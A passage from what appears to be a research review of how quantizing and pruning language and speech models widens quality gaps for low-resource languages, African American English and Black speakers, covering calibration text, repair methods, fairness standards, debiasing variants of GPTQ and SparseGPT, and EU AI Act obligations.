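*Calibrating Beyond English* gives a similar comparison for quantization in newer models. Its researchers quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, using samples in several languages but keeping the total number of tokens the same. They also tried plain rounding, which uses no sample. Dividing their perplexities on Wikipedia by the original model's gives these ratios:

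| Language | Plain rounding | GPTQ, English sample | GPTQ, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| French | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Swahili | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Yoruba | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Igbo | 1.33 | 1.66 | 1.27 |
| Hausa | 1.42 | 1.73 | 1.30 |

The first column is evidence that the calibration text is not the whole cause. Plain rounding treats every weight the same way regardless of language, yet it raised perplexity by 42 percent in Hausa and 14 percent in English. All seven African languages in the test had larger increases than English.

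The second column shows that an English sample can be worse than no sample. GPTQ is a more careful method than plain rounding, but with an English sample it slightly reduced the loss in English and increased it in the other five languages. With the ten-language sample, Swahili and Yoruba lost no more than English, but Igbo and Hausa still lost more than twice as much. Calibration text again seems to explain a large part of the extra loss, and all of it in some languages.

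In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, plain rounding raised perplexity by about 11 percent in English, and only Swahili and Zulu had larger increases, by a small margin. Calibrating GPTQ on an English sample reduced the English increase to 7 percent, but perplexity rose by more than that in seven of the nine other languages. In this model, English calibration created most of the inequality, mainly by reducing the loss in English.

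Weakly learned languages do not always seem to lose more under quantization. Qwen's perplexity on Hausa before quantization was 24.07, compared with Llama's 11.01, though the two models split text into different tokens. Yet plain rounding raised Qwen's perplexity by only 11 percent, less than it raised Llama's. A model that is already poor at predicting a language may have little ability left to lose, so the largest losses may fall on languages that a model has learned moderately well.

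Other methods that use no calibration text also produced unequal losses. This happened with Soualhi's 4-bit format in Swahili and Yoruba, and with Khalid and colleagues' random pruning on rare medical images. It also happened with magnitude pruning on AAE tweets, but not on books at 50 percent sparsity.

Xu and colleagues' results fit the calibration explanation particularly poorly. On tweets, the three pruning methods calibrated on English web text from C4 widened the gap for AAE less than magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text, and at 60 percent sparsity they narrowed it. If the calibration text were the main source of harm to AAE, they should have widened the gap more. Magnitude pruning did much more damage overall, so the comparison isn't equal, but it gives no sign that calibrating on C4 harmed AAE disproportionately.

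### Why GPTQ depends on the sample more than AWQ does

Changing the calibration sample altered GPTQ's results much more than AWQ's. Llama's average perplexity over ten languages was 21.62 when GPTQ used an English sample and 18.10 when it used the ten-language sample. With AWQ, it ranged only from 14.53 to 15.00 across all the natural-language samples.

GPTQ's error correction depends on the correlations between inputs, which can differ greatly between languages, while AWQ depends only on which inputs are large. *Calibrating Beyond English* examined two parts of Llama's last layer and found that the same inputs stood out in every language, though their sizes varied. AWQ would therefore protect mostly the same weights whichever calibration sample it used.

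However, in six of the African languages, the 4-bit AWQ model had a lower perplexity than the original. In Zulu, perplexity was 13.41 before quantization and 10.20 after quantization with an English sample. Rounding weights does not improve a model's Zulu by this much, so the AWQ runs may have used different test text or settings. We can therefore compare the AWQ versions only with each other, not with the original model.

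One GPTQ result also contradicts the rule that the sample should match the language. For Llama, a Swahili sample gave worse results than an English one in every language tested, including Swahili, where perplexity was 9.63 instead of 8.73. The researchers suggest that the Swahili text produced too narrow a range of activations, so the quantized model cut off larger values. This explanation is doubtful because GPTQ quantizes only the weights and leaves activations at 16 bits. The sample was machine-translated from English, and the run may simply have gone badly. For Qwen, the Swahili sample lowered perplexity on Swahili from 14.96 to 13.70.

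### Does the sample need the right language or just more variety?

Some calibration samples help a model with languages they don't contain. When Zeng and colleagues pruned BLOOM with Wanda, calibrating on Tamil web text gave a perplexity of 14.14 on English Wikipedia, compared with 16.15 for English web text. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, a GPTQ sample that apparently consisted only of program code gave Llama a perplexity of 14.83 on Hausa, compared with 19.00 for English text. The language of the sample can't explain either result on its own.

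A varied sample may activate more of the network and so make fewer weights look unimportant. *Frequency Matters* (Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method for selecting calibration text, called ZipCal. It is named after Zipf's law, the observation that a few words make up most of any text and the rest of the vocabulary is rare. Starting from an empty set, ZipCal repeatedly adds the passage that contains the most words not yet in the set.

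A sample chosen for vocabulary could pick up distinctive AAE words and still miss constructions that AAE builds from common words, such as the habitual "be". Suppose the sample already contains "she", "be", "working" and "late". ZipCal would then choose "finna cook some gumbo", which adds four new words, over "she be working late", which adds none.

ZipCal beat random selection by a small margin on 11 sets of English questions. Average accuracy for a Llama-3.1-8B chat model rose from 61.51 to 62.20 percent under Wanda with a quarter of the weights removed, from 59.34 to 60.22 under GPTQ, and from 56.97 to 57.55 under AWQ. Word variety may not explain the whole gain, because ZipCal also tends to choose longer passages. When Monaco and colleagues cut every passage to 64 tokens, ZipCal went from half a point ahead of a slower selection method under Wanda to 2.9 points behind it.

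ZipCal's tests also used calibration samples in English, Spanish and Chinese, and the best sample was often not in the language of the test. For example, scores on Spanish exam questions were higher after calibration on Chinese. All three languages are plentiful in training data, so a mismatch may do little harm. Zeng and colleagues found that suitable samples helped most for languages with far less text. ZipCal's tests did not include any such language or any dialect.

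### Repairing a model after quantization

Many users have only a finished low-bit model, so they cannot choose its calibration text. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* describes a way to repair such a model one language at a time. The paper starts from the 3-bit Qwen2.5-3B mentioned earlier, which was quantized with GPTQ using English calibration text.

For each language, the method trains a small correction to every linear layer and leaves the quantized weights W_q unchanged. The layer's output for an input x becomes

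$$\hat{y} = W_q\,x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,A\,B\,x$$

The matrix B reduces the input to two numbers, and A spreads them over all the outputs. In a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, A and B together contain 8,192 numbers, while the layer itself has 4.2 million weights. The corrections for one language add 0.12 percent to the size of the model. Training them takes 256 passages and less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. When the user's language is known, the program switches to the corrections for that language.

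In Arabic, quantization raised perplexity from 7.99 to 34.91, and the correction lowered it to 13.70. This reversed 79 percent of the increase in perplexity, or 63 percent of the increase in log-loss. The corrected model's perplexity was still 1.71 times the original's, compared with 1.35 times in English without any correction. Across the eight non-English languages, the method reversed an average of 63.5 percent of the increase in perplexity in Qwen and 69.1 percent in a Llama model of the same size.

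The paper treats this as evidence that quantization error depends on language because the calibration sample was English. But the experiment did not vary the calibration text, and training a correction on Arabic would probably reduce perplexity on Arabic whatever had caused the damage. The paper also tested the corrections on the same kind of web text used to train them, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to that style. Training the same correction on the uncompressed model would show how much.

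A single correction trained on a mixture of languages did nearly as well as separate corrections for each language, which suggests that much of the damage was common to all of them. On four languages in Qwen, the single correction recovered 64.6 percent of the lost perplexity on average, compared with 65.4 percent for the separate ones. The separate corrections were 8.9 points better in Arabic and 15.8 points worse in French.

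### Why accuracy recovers less than perplexity

The corrections helped much less on exam questions. Qwen answered 50.0 percent of the Korean questions correctly before quantization and 28.1 percent afterward, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The correction raised this to 35.9 percent. Averaged over the eight languages, the corrections recovered 28 percent of the lost accuracy in Qwen and 17 percent in Llama, although they had reversed more of the perplexity increase in Llama.

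To explain this, *Language-Conditional Dequantization* measured how far quantization had changed each layer's output:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert y_{16} - y_{3}\rVert}{\lVert y_{16}\rVert}$$

Here y_16 is the layer's output in the 16-bit model and y_3 is its output in the 3-bit model. The largest errors in Qwen were in layers 18 to 30 of 36. In Llama they were earlier, in layers 7 to 14 of 28, so at least half of its layers received faulty inputs.

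According to the paper, errors in late layers mostly distort the final choice of the next word, and a small correction can fix that directly. Errors in early layers also distort the intermediate results that later layers need to answer a question, and correcting one layer's output cannot undo all the effects. Perplexity can therefore recover in both models, while accuracy recovers mainly in Qwen.

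The paper tested this by correcting only half of the layers. In Llama, correcting the first half recovered about 10 points more perplexity than correcting every layer, and 43 points more than correcting the second half. On the exam questions, correcting the first half recovered only 9.5 percent of the lost accuracy, while correcting every layer recovered 17 percent. This suggests that perplexity and exam accuracy depend partly on different layers.

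The evidence for the account is thin. Qwen's worst layers are in its second half, but correcting that half worked no better than correcting the first. Concentrating the correction on Llama's worst layers did worse than spreading it evenly. The two accuracy figures may not cover the same languages, since the half-model tests used four languages and the 17 percent is an average over eight. The full correction also recovered 71 percent of Qwen's lost perplexity in Chinese in the main experiment but only 19 percent in the later one, though the paper says the settings were the same.

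Much of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Most words in a web page are predictable from grammar and common phrases, and a correction trained on 256 passages can restore those predictions. But exam questions depend on particular facts and steps of reasoning that the passages mostly don't contain, so the model can't use the passages to relearn what quantization damaged.

Better calibration samples also improve perplexity more than accuracy. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the proportional sample cut average perplexity after Wanda by more than half, but average accuracy rose only from 55.36 to 55.49 percent, compared with 57.63 percent for the original model. Some of the tests could hardly have detected a larger gain. On one set of two-choice questions, even the uncompressed model scored only 53.94 percent in Swahili, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In *Calibrating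 Beyond English*, calibrating GPTQ with text from 112 languages raised Llama's exam accuracy from 48.90 to 50.45 percent, with an uncertainty of about 1.1 points on each figure.

Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models* (later retitled *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning*), pruned multilingual models using calibration samples in different languages. Calibrating in the language a model would be used for helped it predict text in that language but did not reliably improve its performance on tasks. Their analysis suggests that pruning keeps the strong features that distinguish languages but may lose subtler ones that support knowledge and reasoning in every language. A sample in the right language would protect the language-specific features more than the subtler ones.

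Another approach is to change the pruning rule. In *M-Wanda*, Choenni and Titov found that even moderate pruning substantially harms multilingual performance. The original Wanda score combines all the calibration text into one norm for each input, and they added information about how activations differ between languages.

### Calibrating on dialect

None of these experiments used dialect text for calibration, and *Language-Conditional Dequantization* lists dialect among its open questions. The results for languages may not carry over to dialects, because an English sample probably already protects many of the weights that AAE needs, so a better sample may help less than it does for other languages. A sample that matched the proportions of the training data would hardly help, because that data contains so little AAE.

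Researchers could test the role of calibration text directly by pruning Llama-2 and a newer model with Wanda and SparseGPT. They would remove half the weights in the 2:4 pattern, where the losses are large enough to measure. The calibration samples would contain 0, 5, 25 and 100 percent AAE tweets, with the rest from C4. A second series would use White-aligned tweets in the same proportions, matched for length, to separate the effect of dialect from that of informal spelling. Magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text, would provide a baseline. The researchers would then measure the extra loss on paired AAE and standard texts by people whose writing was not in the samples.

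If AAE tweets reduced the extra loss and White-aligned tweets did not, the cause would be the dialect's absence from the calibration text, which developers could fix easily. If both kinds of tweets helped equally, the problem would be the polished style of the usual calibration sample. If neither helped and magnitude pruning produced a similar extra loss, the more likely cause would be that the models learned the dialect weakly in training. The test would be informative only if the models had a measurable extra loss, which is uncertain given the mixed results from tweets and books. Even if new calibration text removed all the extra loss, the gap that existed before compression would remain.

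## Does a rise in perplexity mean worse service for some people?

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text. A model can get worse at this without getting worse at what people use it for, such as answering questions, taking dictation and completing tasks. Suppose someone asks "I'm finna move, what should I pack first?" and compression has halved the probability the model gives to "finna". If the model still interprets the question correctly, the user loses nothing. But the lower probability may mean that the model now handles African American English worse in general, in which case it will misinterpret other questions. To find out, researchers have to count errors that a user would notice.

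### Speech recognition after pruning

Users of speech recognition see its errors as wrong words in the transcript. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* tested systems in which an encoder from OpenAI's Whisper model converts sound into numbers. A small connecting network passes these to the language model Qwen2.5-3B, which writes the transcript. The researchers removed the encoder's top layers two at a time and retrained the connecting network after each cut. They used no information about the speakers' backgrounds in training.

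They then tested the systems on Fair-Speech, a set of 26,417 English recordings with labels for the speaker's ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. The word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number spoken. With the largest encoder, which has 32 layers, the rates in percent were as follows:

| Speakers | Unpruned | 2 layers removed | 4 removed | 6 removed | 8 removed |
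|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7 | 13.1 | 16.3 | 22.2 | 26.5 |
| Native Hawaiian | 13.4 | 13.7 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 31.4 |
| Hispanic | 20.0 | 19.2 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 33.9 |
| White | 20.6 | 20.1 | 22.7 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Native American | 21.5 | 19.0 | 22.1 | 29.0 | 33.5 |
| Middle Eastern and North African | 23.0 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 34.2 | 37.3 |
| Black | 27.2 | 28.1 | 34.3 | 42.8 | 51.0 |
| All | 21.6 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 32.0 | 37.6 |

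Removing two layers lowered the overall error rate by half a point but raised it by 0.9 points for Black speakers. A developer who checked only the overall rate would have taken the pruned system for an improvement. This result is one of the study's least certain, because the researchers trained the connecting network only once at each depth. Their significance test resampled the recordings, so it did not account for chance differences between training runs. The 2.5-point drop for Native American speakers in the same step may also have more to do with retraining than with pruning. With the two smaller encoders, the first cut raised the overall rate by 2.3 and 10.8 points, which a developer would have noticed.

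The widening at eight layers is too large to dismiss. In a 100-word message, a Black speaker would see about 24 more errors than before and an Asian speaker about 13 more. The choice of measure matters again for these two groups, which the study compares throughout. The difference between them grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, while the ratio fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92. Between Black and white speakers, both measures rose, the difference from 6.6 to 19.3 points and the ratio from 1.32 to 1.61.

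Men had a higher error rate than women before pruning, and that gap grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points. The gap between the poorest and most affluent speakers grew from 5.9 to 7.2 points, but the ratio of their error rates fell from 1.36 to 1.24. The age gap narrowed because the error rate rose most slowly for the oldest speakers, who had the highest rate at first.

Further training did not close the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers. The researchers added LoRA, a small set of trainable weights, to the language model. With eight encoder layers removed, adding LoRA lowered the error rate from 26.5 to 22.2 percent for Asian speakers but only from 51.0 to 49.3 percent for Black speakers.

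Tests on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' speech recordings, did not show the same hidden widening. In English, error rates rose from 11.1 to 17.8 percent for American accents and from 15.8 to 24.8 percent for Indian and South Asian accents. The ratio between the two barely changed, from 1.42 to 1.39, and the overall error rate rose from the first cut. In Dutch, the ratio between Belgian speakers and speakers from the Netherlands stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. The Danish test had too few labeled recordings to compare groups.

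These results don't contradict the ones from Fair-Speech, because Common Voice labels accents instead of ethnicity. The systems were also trained on Common Voice recordings, so Fair-Speech was less like their training data. Pruning may do more relative harm to a group when its speech is unlike the training data, but one pair of datasets isn't enough to establish that.

We can learn little about text from these numbers, because the researchers pruned only the part that processes sound and left the language model intact. They also cite earlier work in which five commercial systems had error rates of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, and the gap remained when both groups said identical phrases. Pronunciation must therefore cause much of the gap, and text models don't process pronunciation. The study does show that pruning can raise one group's error rate far more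 than the overall rate, so developers have to measure each group separately to detect this.

### Which abilities survive in text models

Compressed text models keep some abilities much better than others. Von Rad and colleagues divided each compressed model's scores by the original model's. For Llama-3.1-8B, the percentages retained were as follows:

| Version | Knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions |
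|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| SparseGPT, 50% removed | 85.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 83.7 | 40.2 | 73.0 |

Someone using the Wanda version for schoolwork would quickly notice the difference, because its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 76.8 to 19.5 percent. The instruction scores are less certain because they come from only 300 prompts. The knowledge scores probably overstate how much the compressed models know, because the questions came with answer choices. When Wu and Semenova had the same model answer from memory, quantizing it to 4 bits with GPTQ made it get more than a fifth of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong.

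Perplexity does not predict these losses well. Removing half the weights with SparseGPT multiplied perplexity on WikiText-2 by 1.14 in both the 1.7-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3. On the mathematics problems, the smaller model's score fell from 69.0 to 17.9 percent and the larger model's from 88.0 to 63.2 percent. The perplexities come from versions without chat training, so the comparison is imperfect, but the same relative rise in perplexity can evidently accompany very different losses.

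The multilingual results bear more directly on who loses. Von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss in languages with less training text, but they did not correct for guessing. Guessing among the four choices would earn 25 percent, and subtracting that from each score changes the result for pruning:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Ten high-resource languages | Five low-resource languages | Score above guessing kept, high | Score above guessing kept, low |
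|---|---|---|---|---|
| uncompressed | 60.3% | 47.5% | – | – |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 57.9% | 46.9% | 93% | 98% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 52.2% | 43.7% | 77% | 83% |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 45.1% | 31.8% | 57% | 30% |

Quantization lowered scores in the low-resource languages no more than in the others, but pruning removed more than two-thirds of their margin above guessing. Qwen2.5-7B withstood pruning better, keeping 86 percent of that margin in the high-resource languages and 78 percent in the low-resource ones. The low-resource group includes Korean and Indonesian, which have plenty of text online, so the group's average probably understates the loss in the languages with the least text. In Yoruba, the pruned Llama scored 22.8 percent, no better than guessing.

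### An agent that fails more often but finishes as many tasks

Even counting completed tasks can miss damage. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by calling software tools. The agents handled customer requests in a simulated shop and a simulated phone company, with another language model playing the customer.

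On the phone company tasks, Google's Gemma-4-31B completed 66.7 percent at 16 bits and 65.4 percent at 4 bits, a difference well within chance. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. Nearly all of these calls were for actions that only the customer could take, such as switching airplane mode on or off. The 16-bit model made the same mistakes less often, and only 3 of the 4-bit model's 1,646 wrong calls named a tool that the 16-bit model had never tried to use.

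The completion rate stayed level because the test allows ten failed calls in each conversation. After at least one failure, the agent still completed the task 55 percent of the time at either precision. When Jang and colleagues used the logs to count only tasks completed with at most two failed calls, the gap between the versions was 16.7 points. This stricter count would be closer to a real service that cancels an order or locks an account after a few errors.

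The rate of wrong calls rose significantly in only two of ten combinations of model and task, and in the other of those two it rose only from 0.26 to 1.21 percent. Jang and colleagues did not compare groups of users, but their test could be extended to do so by having the simulated customer write in AAE or Swahili and counting failed calls as well as completed tasks. If compression mostly multiplies mistakes that a model already makes, people whose language caused more mistakes before compression could see the largest increase in failures.

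### From unequal loss to unfairness

The case that compression is unfair to some groups has four premises:

1. Compression harms a model's performance more on some groups' language than on others'.
2. Those groups depend more on compressed models.
3. The loss leaves them worse off.
4. The developer could have made a fairer choice.

The evidence for the first premise is good for languages such as Swahili, at least in small models quantized to 3 or 4 bits and in models pruned using English calibration text. The evidence for AAE is mixed.

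The second premise, that people whose text is underrepresented are more likely to use compressed models, is plausible but nearly untested. Ahia and colleagues noted that communities with little text also tend to have little computing power. A person without a reliable connection may need a model that runs on a phone, where, as von Rad and colleagues put it, compression is "a constraint rather than a choice". But hobbyists in rich countries also run compressed models, and large companies use quantization in their own services. Testing the premise would require figures on how often each group's requests go to a compressed model, and at what precision.

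Either of the first two premises can lead to unequal harm without the other. Suppose compression adds 5 wrong answers per 100 questions in every language. If one group sends 80 of its 100 questions to a compressed model and another sends 20, the first group gets 4 extra wrong answers and the second gets 1. If everyone instead uses the same compressed model, but compression degrades it more in one group's language, that group is harmed more.

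Whether the loss leaves people worse off depends on the kind of harm, and a rise in perplexity on AAE is at most evidence of one kind, worse service. Service is unequal when transcripts contain more errors for Black speakers. Output that presents the grandfather as the one who cannot use a phone is stereotyping, even if the model works well for older users. Unfair allocation can occur when a model's output helps decide who gets a loan or a job. One kind of harm can lead to another, for example if an employer ranks applicants using faulty transcripts of their interviews.

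The third premise needs a direct test for text in dialect. A researcher could give a model Yang's paired questions in AAE and standard English before and after compression, then compare how many correct answers the model loses on each version.

The fourth premise is often true. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, a ten-language sample greatly reduced Llama's loss in Hausa without making the model larger. In the speech study, Whisper's medium encoder has 24 layers, the same number as the largest encoder after eight are removed. The unpruned medium encoder had error rates of 27.0 percent for Black speakers and 12.5 percent for Asian speakers, compared with 51.0 and 26.5 percent for the pruned largest encoder, so a developer who needed an encoder that small should have used the medium one.

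For AAE speakers using a 4-bit text model, the fourth premise is weaker. The choice of quantization method hardly affects the gap, so training the model on more AAE would have been fairer. It is reasonable to fault developers for not doing that, but this is not an objection to compression.

### Three standards that can disagree

If a developer measures quality for every group and finds some loss, they could use at least three standards to judge whether it is acceptable. One requires the same proportional loss for every group. Another sets a minimum level of quality for every group. A third requires only that each group be better off with the compressed model than with no model.

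The speech results show how these standards can conflict. The study counts a system as usable if its word error rate is at most 40 percent, which can serve as the minimum standard. For the third standard, suppose the alternative is typing. Typing 100 words takes 150 seconds, speaking them takes 40 seconds, and correcting each error takes 2 seconds.

| | 2 layers removed | 8 layers removed |
|---|---|---|
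| Errors, Asian speakers | 13.7% → 13.1% | 13.7% → 26.5% |
| Errors, Black speakers | 27.2% → 28.1% | 27.2% → 51.0% |
| Same proportional rise in errors? | no | nearly |
| Both groups at or below 40%? | yes | no |
| Faster than typing for both? | yes | yes |

With two layers removed, errors fell for one group and rose for the other, which violates equal proportional loss, but the service is still usable for both groups. Removing eight layers raised errors about 1.9 times for both groups and put the error rate for Black speakers above the limit. Even then, a Black speaker can dictate and correct 100 words in 142 seconds, slightly less time than typing them would take.

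The third result depends on how long each correction takes. At 3 seconds per error, a Black speaker would need 193 seconds and an Asian speaker about 120, so the pruned system would save time for only the Asian speaker. Someone who cannot type might benefit in either case.

Whether the proportional loss is equal also depends on whether one counts errors or correct words. Errors rose by nearly the same factor for both groups, but the number of correct words per 100 fell from about 86 to 74 for Asian speakers (15 percent) and from about 73 to 49 for Black speakers (33 percent). A developer could truthfully report either that pruning affected both groups equally or that Black speakers' proportional loss was twice as large.

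The minimum level is the most useful standard for deciding whether to release a model, because it concerns whether a person can use the product. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the level, and the study gives no evidence from users to support 40 percent. Proportional loss is better for finding out what compression did. Comparing the compressed model with having no model is too easy a test, since a very poor transcript may still be better than nothing. A more demanding test would compare it with the best alternative people could realistically use, such as the medium encoder.

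### Methods that reduce stereotyping

Two recent methods change the compression procedure to make models less biased. *Fair-GPTQ* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2025) modifies GPTQ, and *Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) modifies SparseGPT. Both use pairs of sentences such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive" as calibration text. X₀ and X₁ denote a layer's inputs from the two sentences, and W and W′ denote its original and compressed weights.

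GPTQ and SparseGPT try to keep W′X close to WX. Fair-GPTQ adds a penalty on any difference between the layer's outputs for the two sentences, with a strength α that the developer chooses:

$$\alpha\,\lVert W'(X_0-X_1)\rVert^2$$

Debias-SparseGPT instead penalizes a change in that difference:

$$\lVert W(X_0-X_1)-W'(X_0-X_1)\rVert^2$$

Suppose a layer originally produces 5 for one sentence and 3 for the other, a difference of 2. Three compressed versions might produce these outputs:

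| Compressed outputs | Ordinary squared error | Debias-SparseGPT's penalty | Fair-GPTQ's penalty, before multiplying by α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 and 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 5.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 |
| 4.5 and 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary error does not distinguish between the three versions. Debias-SparseGPT favors the top one, which keeps the original difference, because it is meant to stop pruning from adding bias. Fair-GPTQ is meant to make the model less biased than the original, so it favors the bottom one, which shrinks the difference.

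Fair-GPTQ and Debias-SparseGPT both raised scores on UnQover, a stereotyping test in which the text never contains the answer and the correct response is always that it can't be determined. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 35.6 percent before compression, 33.3 with GPTQ and 58.9 with Fair-GPTQ. Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.1 percent before compression and, with a quarter of its weights removed, 35.6 with SparseGPT and 60.5 with Debias-SparseGPT. A model that always declined to choose would get full marks on UnQover, so part of these gains could come from the models declining more often. On BBQ questions that do contain the answer, Fair-GPTQ reduced OPT-6.7B's bias score for nationality, gender and religion but increased it for disability and race.

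The improvement can come with worse prediction. GPTQ raised OPT-6.7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 10.24 to 10.83, while Fair-GPTQ raised it to 13.21, so log-loss rose about four and a half times as much with Fair-GPTQ as with GPTQ. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods gave almost equal perplexities, 7.37 and 7.38.

Debias-SparseGPT also failed to help on UnQover under the 2:4 pattern. Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.2 percent before pruning, 28.5 percent after SparseGPT and 24.9 percent after Debias-SparseGPT. The calibration sentences contained only about 4,000 distinct tokens. Adding 256 varied conversations raised the score to 42.5 percent with SparseGPT and 47.3 percent with Debias-SparseGPT, so broader calibration text helped more than the new penalty did.

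Neither method is designed to preserve performance on dialect, and the stereotype pairs are in standard English. If the extra penalty raises perplexity in general, as it did in OPT-6.7B, the model may also get worse at handling dialect, though neither paper tested this.

A researcher could adapt the idea by pairing AAE sentences with their standard English equivalents. Debias-SparseGPT's penalty would be the safer choice, because Fair-GPTQ's would reduce the model's sensitivity to the difference between dialects. That might make its answers to the two dialects more alike but could weaken its ability to write AAE. Both penalties would also be hard to apply, because they subtract one sentence's inputs from the other's token by token, and "she at work" has fewer tokens than "she is at work". Adding AAE to the calibration text would avoid this problem.

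### Must developers test a compressed model again?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, including details of how they developed the model, and to give information to companies that build on it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the computing used to train the original model counts toward the total for quantized and distilled versions. A small version of a large model can therefore still be a general-purpose model under these rules.

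However, a compressed version does not normally count as a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that any further development by the original provider counts as part of the same model. Another company becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original's training compute.

Quantization takes far less computation than that threshold. Von Rad and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ in 10 minutes. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of a recent data-center processor, that is 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The general-purpose rules begin to apply to models trained with 10²³ operations, and the threshold for such a model, a third of that figure, is more than 50,000 times what GPTQ used. Even a company that crossed the threshold would have duties only for its own modification,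 such as adding to the original documentation, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

The compute threshold therefore gives a company that quantizes someone else's model no reason to test it again, even if quantization makes the model much worse in a particular language. Stricter rules may apply when the model is part of a high-risk system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses how changes that affect a system's compliance or intended purpose can trigger new obligations. Compression that made a system much less accurate for some users could plausibly be such a change.

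Proskurina and colleagues note that the licenses for Llama, Vicuna and Gemma also cover compressed versions, treating them as derivatives subject to the rules for distributing modified models. Rules on distribution do not in themselves require anyone to measure quality by language or dialect.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, describes a better test of whether a modified model is new, which is to measure changes in its abilities or individual answers. It also considers indirect signs, such as the computing used. The study does not necessarily represent the Commission's position. Comparing individual answers would detect the changes that Wu and Semenova found under GPTQ, which the compute threshold misses. It would detect harm to speakers of AAE or Yoruba only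 if the questions included their language.
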